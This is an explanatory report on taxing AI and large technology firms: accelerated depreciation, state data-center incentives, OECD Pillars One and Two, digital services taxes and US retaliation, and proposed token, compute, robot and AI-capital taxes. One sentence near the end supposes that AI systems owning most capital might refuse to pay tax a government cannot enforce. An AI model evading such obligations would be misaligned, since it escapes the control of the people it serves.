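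The delay lasts much longer if the company keeps investing. The table shows what happens if it spends $60 billion on servers every year, again in billions of dollars.

| Year | Reported profit | Federal tax | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8.4 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 80 | 8.4 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 8.4 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 60 | 8.4 | 14.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 8.4 | 16.8% |
| 6 and later | 40 | 8.4 | 21.0% |

By the sixth year the company is paying the full 21% rate, but in total it has paid $31.5 billion less than 21% of its reported profits. It holds on to that money as long as it keeps buying servers at the same pace. Wamhoff and Gardner compare this to an interest-free loan from the government. At 5% interest, the loan is worth about $1.6 billion a year to the company. If its spending grows every year, its tax rate never returns to 21%.

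The $75 billion therefore overstates the revenue the government has permanently given up. About two-thirds of the savings listed for the four companies come from taking deductions earlier, and the lasting cost to the government of those savings is mainly interest. The remaining third is mostly permanent. Deferral still leaves the government without money it may need this year, and the payment may keep being postponed while the AI boom lasts.

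Immediate deduction has a good economic justification. The government in effect pays 21% of the cost of a data center and takes 21% of what it earns, so a project that earns only the normal return owes nothing overall, and the tax falls on returns above that level, known as economic rent. The argument fails if the company also deducts interest on the money it borrowed, because the tax system then subsidizes projects that would otherwise not be worth building. It also doesn't justify deductions for past spending. A 2017 law made companies spread deductions for their research costs over five years, and a 2025 law in effect let them deduct the remaining costs early. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla saved $13.8 billion in 2025 through these early deductions for research they had already done.

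Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel argue in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026) that immediate deduction also favors machines over workers. A business can deduct a $500,000 machine in the first year, but if it pays an employee $500,000 over ten years, it has to spread the deduction over those ten years. This gives the machine a real advantage when the business buys it with a loan, because the business gets the deduction years before it repays the money. If the business pays cash, the treatment is less unequal than it seems, because it deducts both costs when it pays them.

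Congress tried to keep these rates from falling too low with a 15% minimum tax on the profits that the largest companies report to shareholders. But companies can still deduct equipment quickly when calculating the minimum tax, and Wamhoff and Gardner found no sign that it affected the four companies they studied in 2025. Meta had expected the minimum tax to reduce its savings from the 2025 law by about $16 billion. The Treasury Department has since proposed a rule that could restore most of those lost savings.

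Governments can also tax shareholders, but only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing on the gain while holding them. If the founder dies without selling, the heirs never owe income tax on that gain either. This makes low corporate taxes matter more, because if a company's main owners never sell, its profits may go largely untaxed.

### State tax breaks for data centers

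Most states also give up revenue, usually by exempting data center equipment from sales tax. News From The States reports that 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers. A 6% sales tax on $10 billion of servers would raise $600 million, and the same amount again each time a company replaced them. At least 14 states don't disclose how much revenue they lose to these incentives, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited by Fortune (2026).

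States have underestimated the cost of their tax exemptions for data centers. When Virginia approved its exemption in 2008, it expected to lose about $1.5 million a year, but the exemption cost $750 million in 2023, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. Georgia raised its estimate of the cost for the 2026 fiscal year by 664%, to $2.5 billion, AutoInformed reported. Louisiana is giving Meta $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single $10 billion data center, according to an analysis cited by Fortune.

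These estimates assume that the companies would have built in the same state anyway. If a data center would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the state loses no sales tax by exempting it, and may gain some jobs and property tax. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, argues in an interview with Spotlight PA (2026) that Pennsylvania would drive investors away if it dropped an exemption that most states offer.

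That may be true for Pennsylvania, but it is a weak argument for the exemptions as a whole. Companies need most of these data centers to be in America, so the states are largely competing over where in the country they go, and together would collect more tax if none of them offered a discount. *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that about two dozen of the 38 states were considering cutting back their incentives in 2026. Cutting back is less risky for each state if its neighbors do the same.

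## Can a country tax the profits that foreign technology firms earn from its residents?

Tens of millions of people in France and Britain use Google and Instagram, but the services' owners can report much of the resulting profit in other countries. A government can easily tax the wages of a foreign company's local staff and the profit the company reports locally, but it has much more trouble taxing profit that the company earns from the country's residents and reports elsewhere.

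### How profit leaves a country

Companies mostly pay profit tax where they produce. Under the usual tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office, factory or other fixed place of business there. A German carmaker that exports to Brazil pays most of its profit tax in Germany, where it designs and builds the cars. But a technology company can serve a whole country with very few staff there. Its most valuable assets are software, patents and brands, which it can move abroad through a contract between two of its own subsidiaries.

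The prices that subsidiaries charge each other, called transfer prices, determine where the profit appears. The rules require subsidiaries to charge what unrelated companies would have agreed on. Officials can check this for a ton of steel, which has a market price, but they have few comparable prices for the rights to Google's search technology because companies rarely sell such valuable assets to outsiders.

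Suppose a technology company's local subsidiary earns €1 billion from advertisements shown to people in a country with a 25% profit tax. Providing the service costs €600 million, so the subsidiary makes a profit of €400 million and would owe €100 million in tax. But it also pays a €350 million license fee to a sister company that owns the software and is based in a country with a 5% profit tax. This reduces the subsidiary's profit to €50 million and its tax to €12.5 million. The sister company pays €17.5 million in tax on the fee, so the group has cut its total tax from €100 million to €30 million without changing the service.

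Google used a more elaborate version for years before ending it in 2020. In 2017 it moved €19.9 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax at the time.

Governments have worked on three remedies: moving part of the profit to the country where the users live, setting a minimum tax rate everywhere, and taxing revenue instead of profit. The table applies each to the example, in millions of euros.

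| Case | Tax where the users live | Tax in the low-tax country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No license fee | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| License fee | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |
| License fee, part of the profit moved back | 31.25 | 13.75 | 45 |
| License fee, 15% minimum tax | 12.5 | 52.5 | 65 |
| License fee, 3% tax on revenue | 42.5 | 17.5 | 60 |

The minimum tax costs the company the most, but the users' country gets none of the extra money. The last row leaves out the deduction from taxable profit that companies can usually take for a revenue tax.

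### Moving profit to where the users are

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed to a two-part tax plan, known as Pillar One and Pillar Two. They negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that runs tax talks that include many other countries.

Pillar One would let countries tax part of the profit that the largest and most profitable companies earn from their residents, even if the companies had no office there. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in revenue. The countries where their customers live would share the right to tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. In the example, profit above that level is €300 million, so the users' country could tax €75 million more and collect €18.75 million. According to the OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution*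 (2023), countries would give up their separate taxes on digital companies in exchange, and Pillar One was meant to prevent such taxes from spreading.

Pillar One needs a treaty, and the treaty can't take effect without the United States, because so many of the companies it covers are American. President Trump withdrew American support for the 2021 deal in January 2025. Alvarez & Marsal's *Taxing the Digitalized Economy* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked and attributed this to complicated rules as well as political differences.

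Interest has since revived. In May 2026 the G7 countries, including the United States, said they expected a progress report on digital tax talks from the OECD by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In October, five years after governments agreed to Pillar One, the countries in the wider tax group asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

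Countries are also negotiating tax rules at the United Nations. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators have published drafts of three binding agreements, including one on taxing services sold across borders, and have about a year left before their deadline. Poorer countries have more influence at the UN than at the OECD, but the United States walked out of the UN talks in 2025. A country could use a UN agreement to tax American companies without American consent, but the United States might still retaliate.

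### The 15% minimum tax

Pillar Two got further because countries could adopt it without a treaty. It applies to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in a country, governments charge a top-up tax to make up the difference. The low-tax country can collect this tax first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates can.

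Low-tax countries therefore have a good reason to raise their own rates, since otherwise another government may take the money. Bermuda introduced a 15% tax for large multinationals in 2025. But the company in the example still saves €35 million by moving its profit, because it pays 15% instead of 25%.

American groups are exempt from much of this system. In 2025 Congress considered taxing investors and companies from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. It dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from parts of Pillar Two. In January 2026 the 147 members of the wider tax group accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. The OECD's secretary-general called this a landmark decision in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025).

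Under the arrangement, a low-tax country can still charge an American group its own top-up tax, but if it doesn't, no other country may collect that tax under Pillar Two. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which lets companies average their taxes across countries. A company that pays 25% in France can use some of that tax to make up for paying 5% elsewhere.

The rest of Pillar Two continues. Countries were due to begin exchanging companies' minimum-tax returns in December 2026, and the OECD planned to start reviewing each country's law in the second half of that year, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026). The exemption weakens the system most where a low-tax country expects to attract American companies by not charging the 15% minimum tax.

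### Taxing revenue instead

A digital services tax applies to the revenue, not the profit, that large technology firms earn from users in a country, so license fees don't reduce it. In the example, a 3% tax raises €30 million wherever the company keeps its software.

Britain has charged 2% since 2020 on revenue that search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces earn from British users. A group pays only if these activities bring in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users, and the first £25 million is exempt. The tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 90% of it from five groups. In the latest year it raised £944 million, which implies roughly £47 billion of taxable revenue, according to official figures cited by Lacey (2026) in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*. Lacey, who writes for a group that campaigns for the tax,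 adds that many of the companies pay more in this tax than in British corporation tax.

The European Union is considering a 3% levy to help fund its budget for 2028 to 2034. It would apply to revenue from digital advertising, online marketplaces and other intermediaries, and the sale of user data. Only companies with at least €50 million of such revenue in the EU and more than €750 million of total revenue worldwide would pay it. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) cites an estimate by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes the levy, that it would raise €35 billion over the seven years.

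A revenue tax ignores costs, so it takes a larger share of profit from companies with low profit margins. A 3% tax takes 7.5% of the profit of a company that keeps 40% of its revenue as profit, but all the profit of one that keeps 3%. Britain reduces this problem by letting companies with low margins pay less and companies that make a loss on the taxed activity pay nothing.

### Who ends up paying?

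Some companies charge their customers for the tax. Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain from November 2020, and Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2%. A surcharge is only partial evidence of who bears the tax in the end, which economists call tax incidence.

In an auction, advertisers can respond to a surcharge by bidding less. The running shop in the earlier search example paid $2.40 per click. If every advertiser cuts its bid by about 2%, the ads stay in the same order and the price falls to $2.35. The surcharge brings the shop's total back to $2.40. Google keeps $2.35 after paying the tax, so it bears the tax even though the surcharge appears on the shop's bill. Advertisers that don't adjust their bids pay more, at least until they notice.

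Google also has less reason than most companies to raise prices in response to the tax. Showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing, so the most profitable price is the one that brings in the most revenue. A 2% tax on revenue doesn't change which price that is, because Google keeps 98% of its revenue at any price.

Amazon is different because it sets its fees directly, and many sellers feel they can't leave. Sellers probably pass some of the fee increase on to shoppers. The British tax covers Amazon's revenue from other companies' sales on its marketplace but not its revenue from selling its own goods, so the tax can help Amazon compete against the small businesses that use its site.

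A 2019 Deloitte study predicted that large internet companies would bear only about 5% of France's tax, but the technology industry commissioned the study and had an interest in the result. The prediction is more plausible for marketplace fees than for advertising auctions.

### Does the value come from the users?

The British government justified its tax by saying that corporate tax rules had separated where companies pay tax from "the place where value is created," according to *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (Binkley, 2026). On this view, Britain should get some of the tax because British users help create a social network's value by writing posts, attracting their friends and supplying the attention that advertisers buy.

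This argument is too broad, because almost every business needs its customers. Brazilian drivers make German cars valuable in the sense that nobody would build cars without buyers. If every country could tax profit because its residents were customers, Germany would lose revenue from its carmakers and France from its luxury brands.

Social media users produce much of what the company offers. That supports taxing some of the profit where they live, but it doesn't establish how much. The argument is weaker for a search for running shoes, where the user contributes only a few words and a click.

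The tax scholar Wei Cui has a better argument, based on economic rent. A platform that has already paid for its software can serve British users at little extra cost, so it will stay even if Britain taxes part of the profit it earns from them. It can't keep that profit by moving abroad, as a factory might if taxed too heavily, because the users are in Britain. The argument is strongest for a dominant, very profitable platform and weakest for a new service that may never recover its development costs.

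American officials call these taxes discriminatory because the thresholds exempt most local companies. The thresholds apply to companies from every country, but governments knew when they chose the rules that most of the companies affected would be American. Any tax on these services might have this effect, just as a tax on large champagne producers would fall on the French. Exempting local rivals is harder to justify, although the exemption also spares small companies a tax that is expensive for them to administer.

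Europe could instead rely on value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, prefers extending VAT to more digital services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Companies collect VAT in the customer's country, so moving their profits elsewhere doesn't reduce it. But VAT is a percentage of the price, so users of a free social network pay no VAT on it.

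### The American response

The United States has threatened tariffs on countries with digital services taxes since France introduced one in 2019. It has usually used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president retaliate after an investigation finds that a foreign government's policy is unfair to American business. In 2021 it approved tariffs on goods from Britain, Italy and four other countries but suspended them while the Pillar One talks continued.

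Canada passed a 3% tax on technology firms' revenue going back to 2022, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal it, giving up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years. Talks resumed, but by August the United States had raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

Trump's threats grew in 2026. On 14 June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its tax, according to 鉅亨網's *#數位稅 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news page. On 26 June he wrote that any country imposing such a tax would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, whatever trade deals it had signed. Binkley noted that it was unclear how Trump would carry this out. The European Commission replied that the EU and its members had the right to set their own taxes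 and would respond quickly to unjustified measures.

About half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or introduced a digital services tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). Governments have responded differently to American pressure.

| Place | Tax | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | Kept it |
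| France | 3% | Kept it and supports an EU levy |
| Poland | 3%, planned | Began work on it in 2026 |
| European Union | 3%, proposed | Put it into budget talks in November 2026 |
| Turkey | 7.5% | Cut the rate to 5% for 2026 |
| India | 6% on advertising, 2% on online sales | Abolished both by April 2025 |
| Canada | 3% | Announced repeal in June 2025 |
| New Zealand | 3%, planned | Dropped the plan in May 2025 |

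Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose from a trade war than from giving up the tax. The EU can retaliate on a much larger scale than Canada can. According to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said after a summit in late November that the levy had "broad support." Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) relayed a report that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over the levy.

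The levy is still far from becoming law. The current plan would bring the necessary legislation back to governments in 2027, and all 27 members must agree to an EU tax. A few of them blocked a similar proposal, first made in 2018, and any country worried about its exports could do the same.

### When the service is an AI model run abroad

An AI company may need even less of a local presence than a social network does. A developer can train a model in California, run it on servers in Norway and sell access to an accounting firm in Portugal. It can also assign ownership of the model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the company a license fee. Tax officials would struggle to check that fee against a market price, because developers rarely sell the rights to a comparable model to unrelated companies.

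Existing digital services taxes would miss much of AI companies' revenue. Most cover advertising, marketplaces and social media, but AI companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and from usage fees paid by businesses. Britain could probably tax advertisements in a chatbot that worked as a search engine, but a monthly fee for help with writing software is much harder to fit into its definition of taxable digital services.

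Pillar One would miss developers that make losses. OpenAI's revenue exceeds the €20 billion threshold, but it has no profit for countries to share. A digital services tax extended to AI subscriptions would collect money from OpenAI anyway, unless the law made an exception for losses, as Britain's does. Such a tax could discourage a useful service before anyone knows whether it will earn economic rent.

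The argument for taxing profits based on users' contributions also changes with AI, because developers train their models on text and images from people all over the world, many of whom have never used the finished product. If writing from Portugal improved a model, Portugal might claim a share of the profit from customers in Japan, but a tax based on where customers live wouldn't provide that share.

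Countries may also lose tax on wages. Suppose the Portuguese firm replaces ten employees, who earn €400,000 in total, with a foreign AI service that costs €100,000. If the government collected 35% of the wages in taxes, it loses €140,000. The firm's profit rises by €300,000, which brings in €75,000 at a 25% rate, so the government is €65,000 worse off until the employees find other work.

Ending profit shifting would recover little of this. Even if the AI company made €40,000 of profit on the sale and Portugal could tax all of it, the government would get only €10,000. Most of the loss comes from turning wages into profits, which the government taxes at a lower rate. Charging VAT wouldn't help much either, because a business can usually reclaim the VAT it pays on its supplies.

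A country can avoid part of the problem if local businesses run AI models themselves. For example, a Portuguese company could download an open-weight Chinese model and sell access to it from servers in Lisbon. The developer might earn nothing from those sales, and Portugal could tax the seller's profit as it would any other local company's.

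## Which taxes could capture the gains from AI without discouraging useful AI?

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on work (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). If AI takes over much of that work, the government will lose revenue just as more people need its help. It could tax AI to make up the difference, but a badly designed tax would stop companies from building or using worthwhile systems.

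### A tax that leaves ordinary projects alone

The best thing to tax is economic rent, the profit beyond what a company needs to justify an investment, because companies would make the same investments without it. A cash-flow tax is designed to tax only rent. It lets a company deduct an investment immediately, and if the company has no profit to deduct it from, the government pays the company the tax value of the deduction in cash.

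If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a project that costs $100 today and returns $105 in a year is only just worth doing. If another project costs the same but returns $200 in a year, most of its profit is rent.

With a 30% cash-flow tax, the deduction is worth $30 at the start, and the government later takes 30% of what the project returns. Investors in the $105 project put in $70 of their own money and receive $73.50, still a 5% return. Investors in the $200 project put in the same $70 and receive $140.

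Even a 3% tax on revenue stops the $105 project. The tax takes $3.15, so the investors get back $101.85, a return of 1.85%, and they put their money elsewhere. The $200 project still goes ahead, because $194 is left after the $6 tax.

The table shows what each project is worth to its investors in today's dollars, compared with earning 5% elsewhere.

| Tax | $105 project | $200 project | Tax revenue, in today's dollars |
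|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $90.48 | $0 |
| 30% cash-flow tax | $0 | $63.33 | $27.14 |
| 30% tax on profit, with the cost deducted a year later | −$1.43, so not built | $61.90 | $28.57 |
| 3% tax on revenue | −$3.00, so not built | $84.76 | $5.71 |

The cash-flow tax raises almost five times as much as the revenue tax, and both projects go ahead under it. Yet digital services taxes and several of the AI taxes proposed in Congress are taxes on revenue.

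### Why governments rarely tax rent this way

Refunds are the main political obstacle to a cash-flow tax. At a 30% rate, a tax that counted all of OpenAI's $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 would have required taxpayers to send the company about $3.3 billion. Norway has taxed oil companies roughly this way since 2022 and pays them the tax value of their losses, but the companies can't move Norway's oil abroad. An AI company could collect refunds in one country while it developed a model, then move the profitable business to another.

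Without refunds, the tax discourages risky projects. Suppose an AI project costs $100 and has an even chance of returning $210 or nothing. The average return is $105, which is just enough for investors who spread their money over many such projects. With a 30% tax and refunds, they put in $70 and get back $147 half the time, for an average of $73.50, so they still earn 5%.

If the government doesn't refund losses, investors in a failed project lose the full $100. Even if successful projects can deduct their costs with interest, they owe 30% of $105 in tax and keep $178.50. The average payout falls to $89.25 on a $100 investment, so nobody invests. A large company such as Google is less affected because it can deduct a failed project's losses from its other profits. A cash-flow tax without refunds would therefore favor established companies over start-ups.

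A windfall-profits tax, which applies when a company's return exceeds a set level, has the same weakness. In the example, a successful project more than doubles its investors' money, which looks like a windfall only if officials ignore that the project was equally likely to fail. A surprise tax on past investments can't prevent those investments, but investors deciding whether to build the next data center will expect the government to impose another.

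Governments can still look for particular sources of economic rent to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) mention land, radio spectrum, monopoly profits and data sets that nobody can reproduce. They also distinguish companies that own AI chips from companies that make them. A tax on owning chips makes every data center more expensive, but a tax on a chip maker's monopoly profit needn't raise the price of chips.

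### What to tax if wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood build a model of an economy in which AI gradually replaces human labor. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the work.) In the model, c is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and e measures how strongly people cut their working hours when after-tax pay falls. The most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of the economy, is

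(1 − c) ÷ (1 + e × (1 − c)).

If e is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 50% of national income when capital receives a third of that income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. All American taxes together now raise about 25%. Labor taxes could therefore become inadequate long before human work disappeared, although a smaller share of a much larger economy could still be more money.

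Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes in that situation. People with no wages still spend money, and a steady consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving. Suppose someone has $100, can earn 5% a year, and pays a 25% tax on everything they buy. They can buy $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, so waiting still gets them 5% more. With a 30% tax on investment income instead, they can have $100 now or $103.50 next year, so waiting gets them only 3.5% more.

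A consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already own, because it reduces what that wealth can buy. In the model, a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes with a uniform consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

A consumption tax captures much less of the gains from AI if the people who own AI companies spend little of their wealth. A founder whose shares rise by $1 billion in a year might spend $50 million. A 25% consumption tax would collect $12.5 million, or 1.25% of the gain. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can charge higher rates on larger amounts of spending and give everyone the same cash payment. That would help with inequality in living standards, but a founder who never spent the money would still control it and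 could use it for political influence.

### Who should pay a token tax?

AI models process text in small units called tokens, each about the length of a short word. A token tax could charge a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. A percentage is more practical because prices change quickly. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens sell for $10, but 1,000% if the price falls to 10 cents. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, questioned in an interview with Bloomberg Government whether officials could identify a single token. A percentage tax mostly avoids that problem.

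Korinek and Lockwood think token taxes should apply to consumers and exempt businesses. Suppose an accounting firm can check its invoices with AI for $100 or with older software for $102. A 3% token tax raises the cost of AI to $103, so the firm uses the older software. This wastes $2, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxes the firm's customers on their final purchases, the tax gives the firm no reason to avoid AI.

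Taxing sales to businesses can also tax the same tokens more than once. If a developer sells $100 of tokens to a company that builds them into a $150 legal research service, a 3% tax on each sale collects a total of $7.50, or 5% of the final price. A company that owned both businesses would pay only $4.50, so the tax would encourage mergers.

A token tax limited to consumers would be nearly the same as the value-added tax that many countries already charge on chatbot subscriptions. It could cover free chatbots if officials assigned a value to their tokens. But AI companies make much of their money from businesses, so exempting those sales would greatly shrink the tax base. A country that wants revenue from business use of AI would have to tax businesses' profits or the goods and services they produce with AI.

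Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, are more enthusiastic about token taxes and propose charging them at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce the tax with existing methods of monitoring the chips that run AI, known as compute governance. For example, an auditor could compare a company's reported sales with the amount of computing it paid for. Enforcement would be much harder when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because nobody makes a sale.

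### Should governments tax chips and robots?

A compute tax is a tax on the chips or computing power used to train and run AI. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid it for now because chips are productive investments, and the tax would fall on their normal return as well as on any profit above that return. They compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A compute tax on AI training also encourages developers to train with less computing, which shrinks the tax base.

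Robot taxes have the same drawback, but the case for them is stronger when workers can't easily change jobs. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that a robot tax makes sense while people who have already trained for routine jobs are still working, because it slows the fall in their wages. Once those workers have retired, the best robot tax in the model is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations.

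This is a reasonable case for a temporary tax if AI replaces one group of workers. The case is weaker if AI can soon do most jobs, because young people then have no safer occupation to choose. The tax also needs a workable definition of a robot. Officials can count mechanical arms in a car factory, but they would struggle to say how many robots a bank has when one program does parts of 500 people's jobs.

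### Does the tax code favor machines over workers?

Bill Gates has called for taxes on AI tokens and robots because he thinks the current system pushes companies to replace people with machines. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor" and notes that employers owe payroll tax only on human wages. American employers pay 7.65% on most wages, so a 3% token tax would close less than half the gap.

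The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo developed this argument in more detail in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that after a 2017 tax cut, the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but software and equipment at only about 5%. In their model, moving to the best possible taxes would raise employment by about 4%. If the government couldn't make all these changes, a tax on automation could help by discouraging machines that replace workers without raising productivity much.

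Suppose an employee costs a company $100, including $25 in taxes, and a machine that does the same work costs $90, including $4 in taxes. The company saves $10 by buying the machine. But if the employee can't find another job and values their free time at $75, society has spent $86 on a machine to free up $75 worth of time, which leaves it $11 worse off.

The result reverses if the employee quickly finds another job that produces $100 of value. Society then gains $100 of output from a machine that costs $86, so it is $14 better off. The case for taxing automation therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers find other useful work, because if they do, the tax prevents worthwhile investments.

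The cash-flow tax described above is designed to collect nothing from a project that earns only the normal return, and most economists consider this a strength. But Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo see light taxation of machines as a problem when the same government taxes wages heavily. Replacing some wage taxes with taxes on rent or consumption would reduce the tax advantage of machines over workers without making useful machines more expensive.

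Taxes might also change the kinds of AI that companies develop. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that a tax on technologies that replace workers could push companies toward ones that help workers do more. But such a tax stops having this effect once machines can do almost everything people do, because companies then have little reason to invent tools for workers.

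### When AI itself owns the capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems own nearly all capital and reinvest most of what they produce. The model could also describe a few people who own AI companies and already have everything they want to buy. Labor and consumption taxes would then not reach most of the economy, and the government would have to tax AI's capital directly.

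In the model, the government takes a fixed share of the AI's resources each year and gives it to people. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves the AI with less to invest, so there is less to tax later. Let t be the tax rate and b the weight that people give to well-being next year compared with this year. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people whether they are rich or poor. People's total well-being is then

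ln(t) ÷ (1 − b) + b × ln(1 − t) ÷ (1 − b)² + terms that don't depend on the tax.

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is highest when t = 1 − b. If people value next year's well-being at 96% of this year's (b = 0.96), the best tax rate is 4%.

Suppose $100 billion of AI capital would grow to $120 billion in a year without tax. A 4% tax on the capital at the end of each year raises $4.8 billion in the first year and lets the capital keep growing by about 15% a year. A 20% tax raises $24 billion in the first year, but the capital then shrinks by 4% a year. From the tenth year onward, the lower tax raises more each year.

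Comparing the 4% rate with the 21% American tax on corporate profits makes it look lighter than it is, because the 4% applies to everything the AI has left after its own spending, including the capital itself. The $4.8 billion tax in the example is 24% of the year's growth. If the capital had grown only to $105 billion, the tax would take 84% of the growth.

The result also depends on the assumption about how people value consumption as they get richer. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general formula, in which g is the AI capital's growth before tax (1.2 in the example) and σ measures how willing people are to wait for a larger total:

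t = 1 − b^σ × g^(σ − 1).

When σ is 1, growth has no effect on the best tax rate, which is 4%. When σ is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood call a standard value, the best rate is 11% if AI capital grows by 20% a year and 20% if it grows by 50% a year. The rate rises with growth because people who expect to be much richer later would rather have more now. Korinek and Lockwood consider values of σ below 1 the most realistic, so 4% is probably too low for AI that grows quickly.

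The discount rate is partly an ethical choice. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in a 2006 review of climate change because he thought future people's well-being should count almost as much as ours. At that rate, the simple formula gives a tax of 0.1%, which would leave people alive today with very little to make their descendants richer.

Korinek and Lockwood's model also assumes that AI can't move its capital to a country with lower taxes and that it always pays what it owes. The second assumption is more worrying, because a government that depended on AI systems for most of its economy might be unable to force them to pay.

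### Should governments fix existing taxes first?

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that governments would do better to improve how they tax capital income than to tax AI specifically. They say a tax high enough to protect jobs by slowing the use of AI would shrink its own base, while one low enough to raise steady revenue would do little for jobs.

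The Congressional Budget Office expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of national income to 175% by 2056. In scenarios projected by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, so debt would still reach about 126% in the best case.

Debt falls most in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy, even though the government taxes those gains lightly. If it taxed them at the same rates as wages, debt would end up below its current share of national income. Gordon and Patel list as options higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a wealth tax, and ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before the owner's death. They also mention a broad consumption tax.

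ITEP supports taxing wealthy investors' gains while they still hold their shares. Such a tax could apply to an AI founder even if the founder's company paid no profit tax. But shares in private AI companies are hard to value, and a founder might owe a large tax on gains that later disappeared. Taxing the gains when the owner dies would be simpler, although the government might have to wait decades for the money.

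A higher tax on all capital income would take some of the normal return as well as rent. It would do the most harm to ordinary savers deciding whether to invest for a 5% return. For someone who helped start an AI company and now has shares worth billions, most of the gain was probably not needed to attract them. A large tax-free allowance for savings would therefore improve this approach.

Gordon and Patel are right that an AI tax at the rates now under discussion can't solve the national debt. But Congress could still pass a small AI tax to pay for a specific program. Their argument is stronger against taxes on compute and business use, which would discourage AI without taxing most of the wealth it creates.

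### Casar's token tax

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most detailed American token tax bill on 6 August 2026. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, the bill would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

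A company that sold all its tokens at market value would always pay the 3%. The token calculation matters when a company charges less than two-thirds of its tokens' market value, such as when it offers a free chatbot. In an interview quoted by Narotzki, Casar said that charging the higher of the two amounts would stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing what counts as a token.

The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The bill's measure of unemployment also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs. All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care and construction.

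Linking the tax rate to unemployment would raise more money when more people needed jobs. However, unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI, so the government would raise a tax on business when companies were already struggling, although the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency. AI could also push down wages without increasing unemployment, in which case the tax rate would stay low.

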